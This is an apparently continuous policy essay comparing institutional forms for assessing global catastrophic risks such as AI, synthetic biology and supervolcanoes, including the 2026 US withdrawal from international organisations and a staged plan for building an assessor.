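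Treaty organisations can achieve a lot when the states that matter accept them. In 2023 the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban confirmed the destruction of all its members' declared stockpiles. But its investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the chemical weapons convention, although most armies no longer had much use for such weapons. States expect far more from AI and biotechnology, so they would probably bargain harder.

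Wilson's priorities also show how quickly a treaty could go out of date. He considered bioengineering the only immediate danger of the three, and discussed swarms of tiny robots that would search for oil underground. Negotiators working from his priorities might have written careful rules for nanotechnology and few for AI. Wilson foresaw this problem and wanted to let states add technologies by vote, but changing a binding rule would still take much longer than revising a report.

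In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered which body could start such a treaty. The UN General Assembly produces more global treaties than any other body, but only states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The WHO's health mandate doesn't cover AI, and the OECD has too few members. They thought the best option might be a new body that first studies the technologies and drafts a treaty later. They also warned of "treaty fatigue", since some poorer countries lack the staff to administer more treaties and some richer ones dislike international law.

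A treaty organisation could demand evidence for its assessments, such as a laboratory's records, whereas a panel has to rely on published research and whatever companies choose to share. But laboratories would have less reason to be candid with assessors whose findings led directly to a ban. It seems better for treaty organisations to enforce rules for particular technologies and pass as much of their data as they can to a separate assessor.

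### Commissions and consortia outside government

Institutions outside government can begin without anyone's permission. They could set up a commission, in which eminent people produce one report, or a consortium, in which several research centres share continuing work. Commissions attract attention but usually disband. The Lancet Commission took almost four years from its announcement to its report, and an update depends on someone paying for the monitor it proposed. A consortium attracts less attention, but it suits a regular assessment better because it can repeat its work with the same methods.

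Governments can also join such an organisation without controlling it. Wilson and Baum's model is the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which in 2013 had more than 200 governments and 900 non-governmental organisations in its network. The IUCN has no power over states, but it drafted the convention on trade in endangered species, a binding treaty that states adopted in 1973. However, trade in rare animals matters much less to a great power than its nuclear weapons do.

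In 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, and several of them put more hope in institutions outside government than in new official ones. One wanted "supplementary spaces" just below the level of regulation, where scientists and regulators could work together. Another, who had worked at a high level in the UN, complained that member states hold on firmly to mandates and money. Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that 16 people are too few to show how common these views are.

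A consortium's main weakness is its limited standing with governments. Astronomers outside the UN can issue an asteroid warning that governments take seriously, because any large observatory can check it. But a consortium's estimate of the danger from AI would rest largely on judgement and on evidence that companies hold, so a government that disliked it could easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few academics.

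### A network of national risk offices

Several governments could also assess extreme risks at home and compare the results. Each country would have a commissioner like the one proposed for New Zealand. The commissioners would agree on definitions, a time horizon and a common list of questions. A small secretariat would collect the answers, ask why they differed and publish the result. Three or four countries could start without waiting for the rest.

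National offices could use secret evidence that no UN panel will see, and their own governments would have more reason to listen to them. They could also press for action at the UN, as Boyd and Wilson urged member states to do in 2020. At present, few governments have anyone whose job is to do that.

But Boyd and Wilson's later article shows how poor the existing national assessments are. They found that Britain's public risk register mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and mentioned AI only once, in passing. Registers tend to cover only the country itself and to rely on historical data. Because the rarest disasters may account for most of the expected harm, Boyd and Wilson suspect that the registers leave out almost all the risk.

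They want governments to rank dangers by the harm to expect in an average year:

expected yearly harm = yearly probability × harm if it happens.

Suppose that a catastrophe with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 would kill a tenth of the people in every country. The average toll would be 50 deaths a year in New Zealand and 80,000 worldwide. If New Zealand paid for a measure that cut the probability by a tenth, it would save an average of five lives a year at home and 8,000 worldwide. An office that counted only New Zealanders would ignore more than 99.9% of the benefit.

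National offices therefore seem well suited to checking whether their own countries are prepared, and less suited to deciding how much the world should spend on prevention. Most early members would probably be rich democracies, and few offices would dare to describe their own government as a source of danger.

### The six forms compared

| Form | Task it suits best | Reason | Main weakness | Consent needed to start |
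|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental panel | Settling basic facts before negotiations | Governments can't easily dispute a text they approved | Slow, and states can weaken or cut alarming lines | Broad agreement among governments |
| Independent UN panel | Regular assessment, including of fast-moving dangers | Experts control the text and have a UN mandate | Governments may ignore findings they never approved | A majority vote in the General Assembly |
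| Secretariat office | Collecting what UN agencies know and following up | The staff and contacts already exist | Depends on the Secretary-General and on scarce money | None for a small project, an Assembly vote for permanent posts |
| Treaty organisation | Rules and inspections for one technology | It can demand evidence | Takes years to negotiate, and key states can stay out | Ratification by each member |
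| Non-governmental consortium | Developing methods and producing a first edition | It can start at once and publish freely | Little official standing and few donors | None |
| Network of national offices | Checking preparedness and using secret evidence | Governments are more likely to heed their own staff | Undervalues harm abroad | Only that of the countries taking part |

No form has all seven of Boyd and Wilson's features. An intergovernmental panel answers to governments, but it is neither apolitical nor quick to adapt. A consortium can be transparent and adaptive but may answer only to its donors. An independent UN panel comes closest for a regular assessment across all hazards. It would still need help with coordination, which the Secretariat can provide, and with new methods, which the research centres can develop.

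### One body or several?

AI and supervolcanoes are a good test of whether one body could assess every existential risk, because assessments of them go out of date at very different rates. A 2027 estimate of the chance of a super-eruption will still be good in 2037 unless volcanologists discover something new. An assessment of AI can be out of date within months, so a five-year reporting cycle would be too slow for it, but yearly reports on supervolcanoes would mostly repeat earlier ones.

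The experts each report needs differ just as much. The volcano report needs geologists, atmospheric chemists and agronomists, whose evidence is largely public. The AI report needs computer scientists and security specialists, and companies hold much of the evidence these experts want. A single committee of 20 would have only two or three members who could judge each subject well. Members would defer to colleagues on subjects outside their own field, so a report in the name of all 20 would have less expert backing than it seemed to.

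A single body would also have one reputation, so critics would use an embarrassing mistake in its AI chapter to discredit its volcano chapter as well.

On the other side, separate panels don't help a government to choose between dangers, because each has a reason to stress its own subject. Small foreign ministries would also struggle to follow eight panels with eight sets of meetings. And separate panels can easily miss combinations of hazards. The number of pairs among *n* hazards is

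*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2,

so eight hazards make 28 pairs. Many of these don't matter much, since an asteroid is no likelier to strike because of AI. But someone has to decide which ones do, and eight panels would need up to 28 separate arrangements to do it between themselves. With a central team, each panel would need only one.

Grant Wilson makes a related argument for a single treaty, which is that separate treaties might leave gaps where the technologies meet. For example, AI can help people design organisms, and engineers can combine biological parts with tiny machines. The argument is more persuasive for studying the technologies together than for regulating them together, because inspecting a virus laboratory and inspecting a data centre require different skills and rules.

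Boyd and Wilson's 2020 recommendation points towards several bodies. The arrangements they hold up as examples range from treaties and inspectors for nuclear weapons to voluntary networks for asteroids. A voluntary network would probably be enough for supervolcanoes too. With synthetic biology, as with nuclear weapons, people create the danger and may hide it, but there are far more biology laboratories than uranium enrichment plants.

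The better arrangement is therefore several specialist panels linked by a small central team. The panels would work at their own pace and keep their own experts. The central team would set common definitions and questions, compare the results and study combinations of hazards. It could organise this work by type of harm instead of by hazard. Boyd and Wilson recommend planning this way, for "obscured sunlight" or "electrical failure" whatever the cause. Work on electrical failure would then cover both solar storms and attacks that use AI.

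The central team risks becoming a weak office that only compiles other people's reports. To prevent this, it would need its own budget, the right to ask every panel the same questions, and permission to publish a comparison even if a panel objected.

### Could it license too much power?

Some critics worry more about a strong body than a weak one. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed making humanity's survival a goal of security policy. Sears used securitisation theory, which describes how leaders can justify measures that would be unacceptable in normal politics by presenting something as a threat to survival. For example, a government at war may censor newspapers.

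Hobson and Corry object first to treating humanity as a single endangered group. Doing so hides that some people cause much more of the danger than others and some are much more exposed to it. Somebody also has to decide what humanity's interest is, and that would probably be people who are already powerful.

They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain, so precautions against risks have no natural end. They doubt that the language of national security can be applied to the whole planet without bringing its habits of secrecy, emergency powers and central control. The result could be a "global security elite" acting for its own interests in humanity's name. They accept that the same framework might instead produce collective measures the world needs, and leave the question open.

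Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies much more to some forms than to others. Grant Wilson's organisation could ban research, restrict publications and track DNA-making machines, so it would need strict limits and an appeals process. A panel that only publishes reports can't force anyone to do anything, but a state could still use a finding about home-made viruses as an excuse to watch its citizens more closely. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp feared.

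An assessor can reduce this danger by studying the remedies as carefully as the hazards. For each measure, it could estimate who would pay, who would gain power and how a government might abuse the measure. Boyd and Wilson include "creeping totalitarianism" in their list of catastrophic risks, so the assessor could treat excessive power as a hazard itself. It should also have no authority to declare an emergency.

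### Would anyone trust it or listen?

A new global institution would also face distrust, including from people who work with such institutions. Nathan and Hyams found that some officials dislike grand designs. One, who worked on health security, spoke of turf battles and mission creep, and concluded that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". These officials preferred to extend existing practices and give many different people a reason to change what they do.

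This is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't show that new institutions always fail. When asked why the International Health Regulations exist, given how selfishly states often behave, the same official said that people naturally focus on what is in front of them. Nathan and Hyams take this to mean that once a policy has money and a clear purpose, it gains momentum and becomes harder to undo. A modest assessment that people find useful could grow in the same way.

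Openness also helps because it lets outsiders look for mistakes, though it can embarrass the body being checked. In 2021 campaigners took New Zealand's Climate Change Commission to court over an alleged error in its calculations. They would have had no chance to find one if the commission had worked in secret.

Even a trusted body may have little effect. Boyd and Wilson call Covid-19 a "black elephant", a disaster that experts widely predicted and governments ignored. Nathan and Hyams point out that many leaders accept climate science and still don't act decisively, so better evidence isn't enough on its own. One of their interviewees compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. Several others expected governments to act only after a disaster.

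One official interviewed said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, while "tail end risk mitigation" sounds like something they already do. Another described persuading an assistant to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which led to significant funding for ethics research. An assessor that wants results should therefore address some of its findings to particular offices and suggest steps that fit their existing budgets.

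A cheap enough assessor can be worth having even though governments ignore most of what it writes. Suppose it costs $5 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of prompting a measure worth $1 billion. Its average benefit would be $10 million a year, twice its cost. Both the chance and the value are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

### The American withdrawal

A government can quickly go from ignoring international bodies to leaving them, as the United States did in January 2026. On 7 January President Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 organisations, 31 of which belong to the UN. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES, the IUCN, the UN climate convention and the UN University. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means the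 United States stops taking part or paying, as far as American law allows.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the 66 organisations the United States is leaving no longer serve American interests. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called such institutions wasteful and badly run, and some of them a threat to American sovereignty. The government had already told federal employees in 2025 not to work on the next IPCC report, according to Pulver's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*.

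The International Atomic Energy Agency, the chemical weapons organisation and the UN's disaster office are not on the list. The United States left two scientific panels that can't make it do anything but stayed in two organisations that send inspectors into other countries, so having few powers did not protect the panels. The most likely explanation is that this administration sees a security benefit in inspections and none in climate science. Another president might choose differently, but a new assessor would be safer if defence and health ministries, as well as environment ministries, found its work useful.

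Other states protested the US withdrawal but did not join it. In January, Hindustan Times' *Global climate efforts hit as US pulls out from key bodies* quoted a climate scientist, Roxy Mathew Koll, who feared a domino effect. That had not happened by November. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that 197 nations were represented at that month's UN climate summit in Turkey and only the United States stayed away. The General Assembly had also appointed the UN panel on AI in February, over American objections.

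Staying in an organisation is easier than making it work, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that the summit ended with few meaningful commitments. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) traces the IPCC's failures to agree on its timetable back to 2024, so they can't be blamed on the American exit. But the remaining members have not yet replaced the money that the United States used to pay.

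An international body can survive the loss of a donor more easily if no donor provides a large share of its funding. The United States provided about a fifth of the UN climate convention's funding, so the other countries would have to pay about 25% more to make up for its loss. If no country provided more than a tenth, the rest could make up for the loss of any one by paying at most about 11% more.

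The United States might also come back. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, John Kerry, the former American climate envoy, told Gelles and Friedman that other countries would welcome its return. A new body should make it easy for the United States to join later and let American scientists take part as individuals in the meantime.

### Starting with little consent

The first step could be a consortium of four or five research centres, working with risk officials from perhaps three countries. They would agree on definitions and publish a trial assessment within two years. Obscured sunlight would be a good first subject, because it covers several hazards and can be assessed without accusing anyone. A second chapter, on AI and updated every six months, would test whether the team could keep up with a fast-moving subject. Fifteen analysts at $200,000 each would cost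 $3 million a year, about a third of the IPCC's budget. The plan requires no vote, but it depends on donors committing for at least five years and at least one government promising to reply.

The UN Secretariat could join next. The Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 could ask each UN agency to name a contact, comment on the trial assessment and say which gaps fall within its mandate. This would need only a small trust fund and no new permanent posts. UN involvement would depend almost entirely on the new Secretary-General's interest, so the consortium should be able to continue without it.

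Supporters could then ask the General Assembly for an independent panel with a central team. The mandate of the panel on nuclear war ends in 2027, so they could begin with a resolution to keep its work up to date. States could later link this work to the panel on AI and add panels for hazards that have none. A majority vote would be enough to create the independent panel, but it would need sponsors from several regions and reliable funding. It would also help if the trial assessment had already changed a decision, such as the size of a country's food reserves.

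Agreements on particular hazards could develop alongside this. The world's volcano observatories could agree on a threshold for an international warning without a treaty. Governments could agree on common safety checks for companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and make them binding if voluntary checks failed. Governments would need the cooperation of the countries where most of those companies operate.

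A treaty organisation with inspectors should come last, and only for a technology where an assessment has shown that weaker measures don't work. For AI, it would depend on the United States and China both accepting inspections of their leading companies. Without these two countries, the treaty would mainly bind countries that don't build the most dangerous systems.
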